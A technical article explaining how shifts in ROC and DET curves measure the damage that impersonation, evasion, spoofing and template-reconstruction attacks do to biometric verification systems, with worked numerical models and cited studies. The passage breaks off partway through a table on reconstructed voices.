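# Using ROC curve shifts to measure the damage adversarial attacks do to verification systems

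## Scores, thresholds and ROC curves in verification

A biometric verification system checks a claim of identity by comparing two samples of a physical or behavioural trait, such as a live face and a photograph on file. It scores how alike the samples are and accepts the claim if the score passes a threshold. Two photographs of the same person sometimes score lower than two photographs of strangers, so a threshold strict enough to keep strangers out will usually turn away some rightful users as well. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every threshold. Researchers who study attacks on these systems often draw the curve before and after an attack and report how far it moved as a measure of the damage.

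### From enrolment to decision

In verification, a person claims an identity, and the system makes a one-to-one comparison between a new sample and the stored record of that identity. In identification, a separate task, the system searches a whole database for an unknown person, and the error rates are different.

The international standard for testing such systems, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), divides the process into enrolment and verification. At enrolment, a sensor captures a sample. Software finds the trait in the sample, extracts features, checks that the quality is good enough and stores the result as the person's reference. In most current face systems, the features form an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image. When someone later claims the identity, the system captures a new sample,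 the probe, and processes it the same way. It may also check for signs of a fake. It then compares the probe with the reference to produce a comparison score and tests that score against the threshold.

How the score is computed depends on the trait. In *Beyond ROC-AUC*, Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026) ran seven openly available matchers, the programs that turn two samples into a score. They used the cosine of the angle between two embeddings for faces and voices, the share of matching bits in two binary codes for irises, and the matcher's own score for fingerprints. Some matchers produce a distance, which falls as similarity rises, but reversing its sign turns it into a similarity. From here on, a higher score means a closer resemblance.

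The operator usually sets the threshold by deciding what share of false claims to accept, often 1% or 0.1%. *Biometric Verification Secure Against Malicious Adversaries* (Bassit, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) describes this practice. The operator fixes this deployed threshold before any attack and keeps it in operation. Many systems allow a second or third attempt, so a single score may not decide the outcome.

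### Genuine pairs, impostor pairs and their errors

To measure errors, a tester needs pairs of samples whose true origin is known from another source. The table gives the basic terms and their alternative names.

| Term | Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine pair | Two samples from the same person | Mated pair |
| Impostor pair | Two samples from different people | Non-mated pair |
| False match rate (FMR) | Share of impostor comparisons that the system accepts | False acceptance rate (FAR), false positive rate |
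| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Share of genuine comparisons that the system rejects | False rejection rate (FRR), false negative rate |
| True match rate (TMR) | 1 − FNMR | Genuine acceptance rate (GAR), true acceptance rate (TAR), true positive rate |

The term "impostor" is slightly misleading. In a standard test, an impostor pair normally comes from two strangers who each presented their own face or finger and did not try to resemble anyone. The literature calls such a person a zero-effort impostor. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary* (2022) prefers "mated" and "non-mated" to the older names, and notes that these trials do not accurately model a system's behaviour when real impostors are present. A low FMR is therefore evidence that the system rarely confuses strangers, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle a determined attacker.

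Many papers treat FAR as a synonym for FMR. ISO/IEC keep the two apart: FMR and FNMR describe single comparisons, whereas FAR and FRR describe whole transactions, including repeated attempts and samples that the system failed to capture. If a transaction allows one attempt, and a share FTA of captures fails, then

FAR = FMR × (1 − FTA)

FRR = FTA + FNMR × (1 − FTA)

With an FNMR of 5% and 2% of captures failing, the FRR comes to 6.9%. The two rates are nearly equal in experiments on stored images or recordings, where capture has already succeeded. The effect of a false match also depends on what the person claims. In ordinary verification, the person claims to be someone on file, and a false match lets a stranger in. An article in Biometric Update, a trade publication, describes a case where a person truthfully claims never to have registered in a database, and a false match leads to a rejection.

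### Building the curve

Suppose a tester has five genuine pairs, with scores of 90, 80, 70, 55 and 40, and five impostor pairs, with scores of 60, 45, 30, 20 and 10. The system accepts any pair that scores at or above the threshold. With the threshold above 90 it accepts nothing, so TMR and FMR are both zero. At 90 it accepts one genuine pair in five, so the TMR is 20% and the FMR is still zero. At 70 the TMR reaches 60%. At 60 the system accepts the first impostor pair, and the FMR rises to 20%. It accepts a fourth genuine pair at 55, a second impostor pair at 45 and the last genuine pair at 40. At 10 it accepts every pair, so both rates are 100%.

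Each threshold gives one point, with FMR on the horizontal axis and TMR on the vertical. Joining the points gives the ROC curve, a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right that climbs one step for every genuine score and moves one step to the right for every impostor score. A perfect system's curve runs straight up the left side and then along the top, while random guessing gives the diagonal. The threshold appears on neither axis, but a tester can record the threshold, FMR and TMR for each point in a table.

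The same staircase gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Each impostor score adds a column one fifth of the plot wide and as tall as the TMR at that point. The five heights are 60%, 80%, 100%, 100% and 100%, so the area is 0.88. The AUC also equals the chance that a random genuine pair outscores a random impostor pair, with ties counted as half. Here the genuine pair has the higher score in 22 of the 25 possible combinations, which again gives 0.88. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

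The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where FMR equals FNMR. In the example that threshold is 55, where the system accepts one impostor pair in five and rejects one genuine pair in five, so the EER is 20%. With real scores, the two rates may not be exactly equal at any threshold, in which case the tester interpolates. Papers on voice usually give the EER as their headline metric, according to the survey by Ahmed and Imtiaz, whereas papers on faces more often give accuracy or the TMR at a fixed FMR. ISO/IEC deprecate both the AUC and the EER as summary statistics.

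Real systems run at such low false match rates that the useful part of an ROC curve is hard to see. An FMR of 0.1% lies one thousandth of the way along the horizontal axis. The detection error trade-off (DET) curve makes this region legible by stretching both axes so that 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% are well separated. It plots FNMR against FMR, so good systems lie towards the bottom left. The axes may be logarithmic or use normal deviates, which replace each probability with the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A DET curve contains the same information as an ROC curve, and the current edition of the ISO/IEC testing standard treats the two as one.

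The size of the test limits how far to the left either curve can be trusted. A test with five impostor pairs can only measure the FMR in steps of 20%. The smallest FMR a test can resolve is roughly one divided by the number of impostor comparisons, as Ahmed and Imtiaz note. A reliable estimate takes many more comparisons. By the rule of thumb in ISO/IEC's testing standard, a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate lies within 30% of the observed one. At an FMR of 0.1%, that means about 30,000 independent impostor comparisons.

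### A numerical model

Ten scores are enough to show the construction, but a smooth model makes it easier to calculate what an attack does. Suppose that impostor scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that genuine scores follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At a threshold t,

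FMR = 1 − Φ(t)

FNMR = Φ(t − 4)

TMR = 1 − Φ(t − 4) = Φ(4 − t)

An operator who wants an FMR of 0.1% needs Φ(t) = 0.999, which gives t = 3.09. The TMR at that threshold is Φ(4 − 3.09) = Φ(0.91) = 0.819. At this strict threshold, the system accepts one impostor comparison in a thousand but rejects 18.1% of genuine ones.

The EER occurs at the threshold t where the two error rates are equal, so 1 − Φ(t) = Φ(t − 4). The bell curve is symmetrical, so 1 − Φ(t) = Φ(−t), and the equation becomes −t = t − 4. This gives t = 2, halfway between the two means, where both error rates are 1 − Φ(2) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3%.

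The AUC is the chance that a random genuine score exceeds a random impostor score, so that their difference is positive. Because the two scores are independent and normal, their difference is also normal. Its mean is 4 − 0 = 4 and its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, about 1.414. The AUC is therefore Φ(4/1.414) = Φ(2.83) = 0.998.

Sweeping the threshold through the model gives these points:

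| Threshold | FMR | TMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 3.09 | 0.10% | 81.9% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Removing the threshold from the formulas gives the equation of the ROC curve, TMR = Φ(4 + Φ⁻¹(FMR)), where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. The same curve is a straight line on a DET plot with normal-deviate axes.

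The model's separation of 4 is realistic for faces. Separation is usually measured by d′, or decidability, which is the distance between the two means in units of standard deviation. Ahmed and Imtiaz measured a d′ of 3.84 for ArcFace and 4.31 for FaceNet, two face recognition networks, on a public benchmark called Labeled Faces in the Wild. The model's normal distributions are less realistic. ArcFace had a TMR of 92.2% at an FMR of 0.1%, well above the model's 81.9%, but its AUC (0.979) and EER (4.4%) were worse than the model's. Two normal distributions of equal width cannot produce that combination. A small group of genuine pairs with very low scores, perhaps caused by poor photographs or wrong labels, could produce it, since such pairs would lower the AUC but leave most genuine scores well above the threshold. The model is useful for estimating the direction and rough size of effects,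 but its exact percentages should not be taken as predictions about any real product.

### Attacks on the score

An impersonation attack raises an impostor's score so that the system accepts him as someone else. An evasion attack, also known as dodging, lowers the score of a genuine pair so that the system fails to recognise the person. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a "concealer" is someone who tries to avoid a match with their own reference. In the model, impersonation raises some of the scores around 0, and evasion lowers some of those around 4.

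An attacker can pursue either aim with an adversarial perturbation, a change to the input, usually small, that is computed to alter the model's score. He might adjust the pixels of his own photograph by amounts that a human viewer would hardly notice, so that the embedding moves towards the victim's. A spoof is a fake trait that the attacker presents to the system, such as a replica fingerprint or a synthetic voice. A good replica scores highly because it resembles the victim's finger, whereas a perturbed photograph can score highly while still looking like the attacker. The standards use a somewhat wider term, "presentation attack instrument", which also covers altered fingerprints and the body parts of dead people.

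Attackers differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and parameters and can calculate how each small change to the input would affect the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access but may submit samples and see the scores, or only the decisions, or may prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one. The result also depends on how much the attacker may alter the input and how many attempts are allowed. Theft of stored biometric data, the threat that Bassit and colleagues address, is a different problem, because the thief wants the data and need not change any score.

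The error rates and curves above come from a setting without attackers. The ISO/IEC testing standard explicitly excludes people who deliberately try to subvert a system. Researchers who compare ROC curves before and after an attack are therefore working outside the standard's scope. They use the curves to measure how much of the system's ability to tell people apart the attack removes.

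## How an attack moves the ROC curve

Each point on an ROC curve corresponds to one threshold, and an attack moves the point by changing its FMR, its TMR or both. Very different attacks can produce the same new curve, so judging the damage requires knowing which scores the attacker altered.

### The direction of movement

Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the curve from two distributions. In the terms of verification, let I(t) be the share of impostor scores below the threshold t, and let G(t) be the share of genuine scores below it. Then

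FMR(t) = 1 − I(t)

TMR(t) = 1 − G(t)

The FMR depends only on impostor scores, and the TMR only on genuine scores. An impersonation attack alters only impostor scores, so it can change the FMR at a given threshold but not the TMR, and the point for that threshold can only move horizontally. It moves right if the attack lifts more impostor scores over the threshold. An evasion attack alters only genuine scores. It lowers the TMR at each threshold without changing the FMR, so the point moves straight down.

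This argument assumes that the matcher stays the same. If the operator also installs a defence that alters the score of every comparison, both coordinates can change. The argument also assumes that the attack works in the intended direction. A perturbation that helps the attacker with some photographs but backfires on others may move some points to the left, and the two curves can then cross. The ratio of genuine to impostor pairs in the test does not matter, because each coordinate is a proportion of only one of these groups.

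The ten scores used earlier to build a curve also give a small example of how an attack moves it. The genuine scores were 90, 80, 70, 55 and 40, and the impostor scores were 60, 45, 30, 20 and 10. At a threshold of 50, the system accepts four of the five genuine pairs and one of the five impostor pairs. The table gives the error rates at the same threshold after three attacks.

| Change to the scores | FMR at threshold 50 | TMR at threshold 50 |
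|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% |
| Impostor scores rise by 12 | 40% | 80% |
| Genuine scores fall by 12 | 20% | 60% |
| Impostor scores rise by 6 and genuine scores fall by 6 | 40% | 60% |

All three attacks produce the same new ROC curve, because the curve depends only on the order of the scores and each attack narrows the gap between genuine and impostor scores by 12. But each attack moves the point for threshold 50 to a different place on that curve. After the first attack, the system accepts twice as many impostors and treats rightful users as before. After the second, it rejects twice as many rightful users but accepts no more impostors. Sameni similarly notes that two classifiers can have identical ROC curves but different accuracies.

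### Comparing the curves before and after

To measure damage, a reader has to match each point on the old curve with the point on the new curve that has the same threshold. ROC plots do not normally show thresholds, but a coordinate that the attack cannot change will identify them. In Sameni's analysis, either coordinate determines the threshold if the distribution behind it is known:

t = G⁻¹(1 − TMR) = I⁻¹(1 − FMR)

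Here G⁻¹(p) and I⁻¹(p) are the scores below which a share p of each distribution lies. Impersonation leaves G unchanged, so a given TMR corresponds to the same threshold before and after the attack, and the reader should compare the curves horizontally at a fixed TMR. Evasion leaves I unchanged, so the reader should compare them vertically at a fixed FMR. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, state the horizontal rule for spoofing, writing that the FMR under attack "must be compared with the original one" at the same TMR.

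The rule is easy to break because face recognition papers so often report the TMR at a fixed FMR. For an impersonation attack, this compares the system at two different thresholds. The lower TMR on the new curve is the rate that would remain if the operator raised the threshold until the attackers' acceptance rate fell back to the chosen FMR. That rate may be useful to someone who plans to retune the system, but in operation the threshold stays fixed and genuine users are accepted at the same rate as before.

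When a test has few scores, the ROC curve has flat steps, and every point along a step has the same TMR, so one TMR can correspond to several FMRs. In the ten-score example, any threshold above 40 and up to 55 gives a TMR of 80%, but the FMR before the attack may be 20% or 40%. This ambiguity is more likely to be a problem for horizontal comparisons, because genuine pairs are usually much scarcer than impostor pairs, which makes the vertical steps larger. A table of thresholds removes the ambiguity.

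If an attack changes both sets of scores, neither coordinate identifies the threshold. This can happen when a tester applies the same perturbation to every probe image, in both genuine and impostor pairs, or when an attacker tampers with the enrolled references, which the system uses for both kinds of comparison. In the last row of the table above, the point moves right and down, so no horizontal or vertical line connects its old and new positions. If an attack shifted every score by the same amount, the curve would not move.

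In such cases the tester has to mark the thresholds on the curves. Martin, Doddington and colleagues (1997) show one way to do this in *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance*. They describe evaluations of speaker and language recognition in which each system had to supply a yes-or-no decision as well as a score, and they marked the error rates of those decisions with an asterisk on the system's curve. If a tester marks the deployed threshold this way on the curves from before and after an attack, the reader can see directly how the error rates at that threshold changed.

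### The shift when scores follow normal distributions

The size of the movement depends on the score distributions. The equation given earlier for the numerical model's curve is one case of a general formula, which Irwin and Hautus (2015) derive in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*. If the two normal distributions have equal width and their means lie d′ standard deviations apart, the FMR at threshold t is still 1 − Φ(t), and the TMR is Φ(d′ − t). Solving the FMR for t gives t = −Φ⁻¹(FMR), and putting this into the TMR removes the threshold:

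TMR = Φ(d′ + Φ⁻¹(FMR))

The whole curve therefore depends on one number, the distance d′ between the means. The area under it is Φ(d′/√2).

Suppose an impersonation attack raises every impostor score in the numerical model by 2. The impostor mean rises from 0 to 2, the genuine mean stays at 4, and d′ falls from 4 to 2. The AUC falls from 0.998 to Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41) = 0.921. At the deployed threshold of 3.09, the FMR rises from 0.1% to 1 − Φ(3.09 − 2) = 1 − Φ(1.09) = 13.8%, while the TMR stays at 81.9%.

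The table follows several points of the curve through the same attack.

| Threshold | TMR before and after | FMR before | FMR after | Approximate increase in FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 5 times |
| 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 50.0% | 22 times |
| 3 | 84.1% | 0.13% | 15.9% | 120 times |
| 3.09 | 81.9% | 0.10% | 13.8% | 140 times |
| 4 | 50.0% | 0.003% | 2.3% | 700 times |

On an ordinary ROC plot, an attack seems to move the points at lenient thresholds the most. The point at threshold 1 crosses more than two thirds of the plot, while the point at threshold 4 hardly seems to move. The relative change follows the opposite order and is largest at the strictest threshold. Secure systems operate at strict thresholds, so an ordinary plot makes the damage to them look smaller than it is.

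The same numbers show what goes wrong with a vertical comparison. On the new curve, an FMR of 0.1% corresponds to a TMR of Φ(2 − 3.09) = Φ(−1.09) = 13.8%. A reader who compared this with the original 81.9% might conclude that the attack had locked out most rightful users. In fact the 13.8% belongs to a threshold of 5.09, which nobody has set. (This TMR matches the FMR under attack only because the attack closes exactly half of the gap between the means.)

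DET axes make the movement uniform. On normal-deviate axes, the curve becomes the straight line

Φ⁻¹(FNMR) = −d′ − Φ⁻¹(FMR)

The line on a DET plot has a slope of −1 whatever the value of d′. The attack in the example moves every point 2 standard deviations to the right, so the new line is parallel to the old one. Evasion that lowered all genuine scores by 2 standard deviations would give the same new line, but each point would move upwards, because the vertical axis of a DET plot shows errors. A reader can estimate d′ before and after the attack from the positions of the two lines. The difference is the strength of the attack in standard deviations.

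A real attack is unlikely to raise every score by the same amount. Suppose that the gain averages 2 but varies from one attempt to the next with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the original score. The impostor scores then have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The formula needs a second parameter, which *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) supplies:

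TMR = Φ(μ + σΦ⁻¹(FMR))

Here μ is the gap between the means in units of the genuine standard deviation, and σ is the impostor standard deviation divided by the genuine one. The AUC becomes Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), and the supplement to *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) proves an equivalent formula. With μ = 2 and σ = 1.41, the AUC is 0.876, and the FMR at the deployed threshold is 22.0%. The average gain is the same as before, but the uneven attack gets more impostors past a strict threshold because its best attempts gain much more than 2. On DET axes, the line moves to the right and becomes steeper. A change in slope is therefore a sign that the attack has changed the spread of the scores, not just their average.

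Whether real scores are close enough to normal for these formulas has to be tested on data. A straight DET curve shows only that some rescaling that preserves the order of the scores would make both distributions normal, because such a rescaling leaves the curve unchanged. Martin and colleagues found that DET curves from speaker and language recognition were roughly straight over much of their range, but they went a little too far in taking this as visual confirmation that the scores were normal. If the scores are normal only after rescaling, the formula for the curve still holds, but a shift of 2 standard deviations on the plot may not be a shift of 2 standard deviations in the raw scores.

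Even a system designed to produce normal scores may not do so on difficult images. Ali, Migliorati and colleagues (2024), in *Cancelable templates for secure face verification based on deep learning*, trained a face network to push genuine and impostor scores towards normal distributions of equal width, with means 40 standard deviations apart. In a normal distribution, 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, 99.3% of the genuine scores were that close to the target mean. On a version of the benchmark with large differences in pose, only 85.3% were, and the TMR at an FMR of 0.1% was 68.3%, although two normal distributions so far apart would produce practically no errors. Estimates of a shift at very low false match rates depend on the tails of the distributions, so it is much safer to base them on measured curves than on the formula.

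### Spoofing one trait in a face-and-fingerprint system

Biggio and colleagues measured the horizontal shift in a system that combines a face matcher with a fingerprint matcher when the attacker has a fake of only one trait. Designers commonly expected such a system to be harder to spoof than a single matcher, because they assumed an attacker would need to fake both traits.

The scores came from the NIST Biometric Score Set, a public collection that covers 517 people. Each matcher gave one genuine score and 516 impostor scores per person, making 517 genuine and 266,772 impostor pairs. The researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, used 80% of the data to fit the decision rule and kept 20% for testing.

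The rule combined the two scores into a likelihood ratio. For each claim, the system estimated the probability of the observed pair of scores for a genuine user and for an impostor, divided the first by the second, and accepted the claim if the ratio reached the threshold. To estimate the probabilities, the researchers fitted gamma distributions to the face and fingerprint scores and assumed that the two scores were independent among genuine users and among impostors. Varying the threshold traces the system's ROC curve, and the earlier argument about coordinates applies to the ratio as it does to a single score.

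The researchers simulated fakes rather than making physical ones. They assumed that a fake would score exactly as the real trait does, which they admit may be too pessimistic. To simulate a fake fingerprint, they replaced an impostor's fingerprint score with that of a genuine user drawn at random from the test set, and left the impostor's own face score in place. They simulated face spoofing in the same way with the roles reversed. Every impostor in the test attacked and no genuine score changed, so the ROC curve could move only horizontally.

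Before the attack, the system had an FMR of 0.001 at a TMR of 0.90, a setting the researchers considered reasonable for fairly high security. At the same TMR, face spoofing raised the FMR to 0.10 and fingerprint spoofing raised it to about 0.70. On normal-deviate axes, these are shifts of 1.8 and 3.6 standard deviations, compared with 2 in the numerical model. An impostor with perfect copies of both traits would produce the same scores as a genuine user, so the system would accept him 90% of the time. With a perfect copy of the fingerprint alone, the system accepted impostors about 70% of the time.

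The decision rule explains why faking one trait is so effective. Under the independence assumption, the combined ratio is the product of a face ratio and a fingerprint ratio. An impostor with a fake finger gets a low face ratio but a fingerprint ratio as high as a genuine finger's, and the product is often large enough to pass. The two attacks probably differed in effect because the fingerprint matcher separated people better, so a good fingerprint score raised the combined ratio more than a good face score did. If so, the trait that contributes most to the system's ordinary accuracy is also the most useful one to fake.

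The test set had only about 100 genuine pairs (a fifth of 517), so each pair accounts for roughly one percentage point of TMR. The simulated fakes drew on the same hundred or so scores. The figure of 0.70 could therefore easily be off by several points. Even so, the increase from 0.001 to 0.10 or 0.70 is far too large for such sampling error to explain, and it supports the researchers' conclusion that spoofing a single trait can defeat the combined system.

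### When a diagonal curve is good for the defender

In the numerical model, an impersonation attack that raised impostor scores by 4 would succeed completely. Impostor and genuine scores would be indistinguishable, and the ROC curve would lie on the diagonal. In the study by Ali and colleagues, however, a curve close to the diagonal is evidence that an attack failed.

Their system protects its stored records by multiplying each face embedding by a random matrix and keeping only the result. This result is called a cancelable template because the operator can discard a leaked one and issue another with a new matrix. The researchers simulated an attacker who had obtained both the templates and the matrices. The attacker first estimated the original embeddings, then used a neural network to reconstruct face images from them, hoping the system would accept the images as the people they depicted.

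To test the images, the researchers formed 30,000 pairs, each containing a reconstructed image and the photograph it came from. They labelled these pairs as matching and used them as the genuine pairs for the ROC curve. For the impostor pairs, they formed another 30,000, each containing a reconstructed image and a photograph of someone else. The TMR was 8.33% at an FMR of 10% and 0.67% at an FMR of 1%, slightly below the diagonal in both cases.

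With these labels, the TMR is the attacker's success rate, the share of reconstructed images that the system accepts as the person whose template he stole. A curve on the diagonal means that a reconstructed image resembles its source no more than it resembles a stranger, so the stolen template has not helped the attacker match that person. If the researchers had labelled the attacks as impostor pairs and plotted them against ordinary genuine pairs, a failed attack would have left the curve near the top left corner. The table shows the four possibilities for a system that is accurate in normal use.

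| Label for a reconstructed image paired with its source | Curve if the attack succeeds | Curve if the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor pair, plotted against ordinary genuine pairs | Near the diagonal | Near the top left corner |
| Genuine pair, plotted against reconstructed images paired with strangers | Near the top left corner | Near the diagonal |

A reader who sees only the curve cannot tell which row applies. The description of the pairs has to settle it.

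An attack might also fail because the reconstruction network is poor rather than because the defence is good. Ali and colleagues checked for this by giving the network unprotected embeddings and comparing the resulting images with the photographs, using a measure of perceptual distance on which lower values mean greater similarity. The average distance was 0.376 to the source photograph and 0.526 to photographs of other people, so the network could recover some of a person's appearance from an unprotected embedding. For images reconstructed from the protected templates, the averages were 0.508 and 0.509, so the protection had removed the difference, at least for this network. Other attackers may work from different information. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026), for example, studies an attacker who sees only whether each authentication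 attempt succeeded, and the diagonal curve doesn't show how well such an attacker would do.

The position along the diagonal also matters. If the reconstructed images all looked like a bland average face, and the system accepted this face as half of the people on file, the TMR and FMR would both be 50%. The point would lie on the diagonal, but an attacker would still get in half the time. Ali and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 50.55%, which does not rule this out, because a system that accepts all pairs and one that rejects all pairs both score 50% on a balanced test. The TMR of 8.33% at an FMR of 10% does not rule it out either, since that FMR comes from the reconstructed images and not from ordinary impostors at the deployed threshold. Their statement that both rates were close to zero in the trained system is stronger evidence for the defence, because it places the system at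 the bottom left end of the diagonal, where it rejects nearly every reconstructed image.

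## Error rates at the deployed threshold

An ROC curve doesn't plot the threshold, so it doesn't show which point on the curve a system operates at. The deployed threshold stays where it was before the attack. Two attacks can therefore produce the same curve but very different error rates, and an attack can do serious damage without moving the curve.

### Why the curve does not depend on the scale of the scores

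Let h be any strictly increasing function, such as adding 2 or doubling, and suppose that every score s, genuine or impostor, becomes h(s). Because h is increasing, h(s) ≥ h(t) exactly when s ≥ t. A system with threshold h(t) therefore accepts the same pairs after the change as a system with threshold t accepted before it, and the error rates match:

FMR after the change, at h(t) = FMR before the change, at t

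TMR after the change, at h(t) = TMR before the change, at t

The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, and h preserves that order, so the old and new curves are identical. The AUC and the EER depend only on the curve, so they do not change either.

This property makes ROC curves comparable across matchers with different score ranges, such as 0 to 1 and 0 to 1,000. The proof also shows that if a system keeps its threshold t after the scores change, its operating point moves along the same ROC curve. The system now accepts a pair if h(s) ≥ t, which means that the original score s must be at least h⁻¹(t). This has the same effect as keeping the original scores and moving the threshold from t to h⁻¹(t).

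### Equal curves with different damage

In the numerical model, genuine scores have a mean of 4, impostor scores have a mean of 0, and the deployed threshold is 3.09. If an evasion attack lowers every genuine score by 2, the genuine mean falls to 2 and the TMR at the deployed threshold becomes Φ(2 − 3.09) = Φ(−1.09) = 13.8%. The system then rejects 86.2% of genuine users, compared with 18.1% before the attack. The FMR stays at 0.1% because the attack doesn't change any impostor scores.

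The evasion attack produces the same ROC curve as the impersonation attack, which raises every impostor score by 2. By the proof above, adding 2 to all scores after the evasion attack leaves the curve unchanged. It also brings the genuine mean to 4 and the impostor mean to 2, the same means as after the impersonation attack. Both attacks reduce the AUC from 0.998 to 0.921 and raise the EER from 2.3% to 15.9%. At the deployed threshold, however, impersonation lets in 13.8% of attackers and doesn't affect genuine users, while evasion locks out most genuine users and lets in no additional impostors.

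Suppose an attack raises all genuine and impostor scores by 2. The ROC curve does not move, so the AUC stays at 0.998. At the deployed threshold, the FMR becomes 1 − Φ(3.09 − 2) = 13.8%, and the TMR rises from 81.9% to Φ(6 − 3.09) = 99.8%. The system accepts as many impostors as it does under the impersonation attack, but a researcher comparing the ROC curves would find no damage. An attacker who could tamper with the matcher or the enrolled references might achieve something close to this. Legitimate users would be unlikely to complain, since the system would accept them more often.

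Real scores can shift in this way without an attacker. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues, 2019) tested four face matchers on 53,231 police photographs of 13,119 people. For every matcher, both genuine and impostor scores were higher among African-American subjects than among Caucasian ones. At a fixed threshold, the African-American group therefore had a higher FMR and generally a lower FNMR. The ROC curves did not show this consistent pattern, as two matchers had the better curve for Caucasian subjects and two for African-American subjects. One matcher had nearly the same separation d′ in the two groups (6.69 and 6.59), although its scores were shifted. The researchers concluded that ROC comparisons between the groups are not relevant to a system that uses one threshold for everyone. The same argument applies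 to comparing clean and attacked data.

A tester can add the missing thresholds to a ROC plot. NIST's *Annex 16*, from the US standards institute's work on face identification, uses grey lines to join points with the same threshold on different groups' curves. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* instead fixes one threshold for each algorithm, at an overall FMR of 0.003%, and compares groups' error rates at that threshold. For attacks, a tester can similarly set the threshold on clean data and report the FMR or TMR at that threshold before and after the attack.

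### Recomputing the threshold after the attack

A researcher who reports the TMR at a fixed FMR on attacked data has usually recomputed the threshold. The table shows the effect in the numerical model for an FMR of 0.1%.

| Change to the scores | FMR at 3.09 | TMR at 3.09 | Threshold that restores FMR to 0.1% | TMR at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 81.9% | 3.09 | 81.9% |
| Impostor scores rise by 2 | 13.8% | 81.9% | 5.09 | 13.8% |
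| Genuine scores fall by 2 | 0.1% | 13.8% | 3.09 | 13.8% |
| All scores rise by 2 | 13.8% | 99.8% | 5.09 | 81.9% |

Recomputing the threshold makes no difference for evasion, because the attack does not change the impostor scores used to set it. For impersonation, recomputing gives the misleading TMR of 13.8% described earlier. When all scores rise, the recomputed figures match those from before the attack and so don't show the damage.

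Recomputing the threshold is still useful for measuring what the operator could recover by retuning. If an attack has raised all scores by 2, raising the threshold by 2 repairs the system completely. After the impersonation attack, no threshold restores both error rates. The operator could choose 5.09 and reject 86.2% of genuine users, or choose 4 and accept 2.3% of attackers and half of genuine users. Unlike the error rates at the deployed threshold, the recomputed rates distinguish a fault that the operator can fix with one setting from a real loss of the ability to tell people apart.

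Retuning also has a drawback that the recomputed TMR does not fully describe. At a threshold of 5.09, the system would accept fewer than one ordinary impostor in five million, so the operator would turn away genuine users purely to stop attackers. The calculation also assumes that the operator has a representative sample of attacks and that attackers will not try harder in response to the higher threshold. It is best to report both sets of figures, with the threshold for each.

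Some attack studies keep the threshold fixed. *Evaluation of direct attacks to fingerprint verification systems* (2022) sets it at false acceptance rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% in normal operation, then measures how often the attacks succeed at each setting. *A Genetic Algorithm Enabled Similarity-Based Attack on Cancellable Biometrics* (2019) uses the equal error rate (EER) threshold, where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal on clean scores. It describes how the attack shifts impostor scores to the right, but treats acceptance at the predefined threshold as the more practical indicator. Both papers measure the attack acceptance rate, the share of attack attempts accepted at a stated threshold. An EER threshold is often much more lenient than one an operator would choose, so attack acceptance at that threshold may overstate the danger to a strict system.

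### Reconstructed handwriting and voices

The EER is measured at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal on the test data, not at the deployed threshold, so an EER computed on attacked data can be a poor guide to how often the attack succeeds. Thebaud, Le Lan and Larcher (2024), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Alignments for Spoofing Behavioral Biometrics*, reported both the EER and the attack success rate for an attacker who steals stored embeddings and uses them to reconstruct a person's handwriting or voice.

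For handwriting, the researchers combined three datasets, which held 21,740 touchscreen drawings of single digits by 376 people, and divided the people into four groups. They trained an encoder to turn each drawing into an embedding and two decoders to turn the embeddings back into drawings. One decoder predicted each point directly, while the other predicted a probability distribution for the next point and sampled from it. To test an attack, they compared the embedding of a reconstructed drawing with that of the original. The attack succeeded if the similarity reached a threshold they had set in advance using ordinary comparisons.

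The reconstructed drawings had nearly identical EERs with the two decoders, 17.72% with the direct decoder and 17.71% with the other. But at a threshold that would accept 0.1% of ordinary impostors, the system accepted 33.4% of the drawings from the direct decoder and 44.3% of those from the other.

The two measures give different results because they compare different things. Thebaud and colleagues computed the EER from the reconstructed samples, to test whether samples made from one person's embeddings resembled each other more than they resembled samples made from other people's. This can be true even if none of the reconstructions resembles the person it is meant to imitate. Their example is a voice conversion system that swaps men's and women's voices. The converted speakers could remain easy to tell apart, which would give a good EER, but the system would not fool anyone.

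The disagreement was more serious in their voice experiment. The attacker had no access to the target system's encoder, so he trained a substitute with the same architecture. Two such encoders place the same voice at different coordinates, so he had to find a rotation that would align the stolen embeddings with his own. The researchers tested the attack with no alignment, with an alignment that needed no matched examples, and with one that used matched examples, which shows the best that any rotation could achieve. The target system had an EER of 2.31% in normal use.

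| Alignment | EER of the reconstructed voices | Attacks accepted at the threshold for 2.31% FMR | Attacks accepted at the threshold for 1% FMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.16% | 81.52% | 6.09% |
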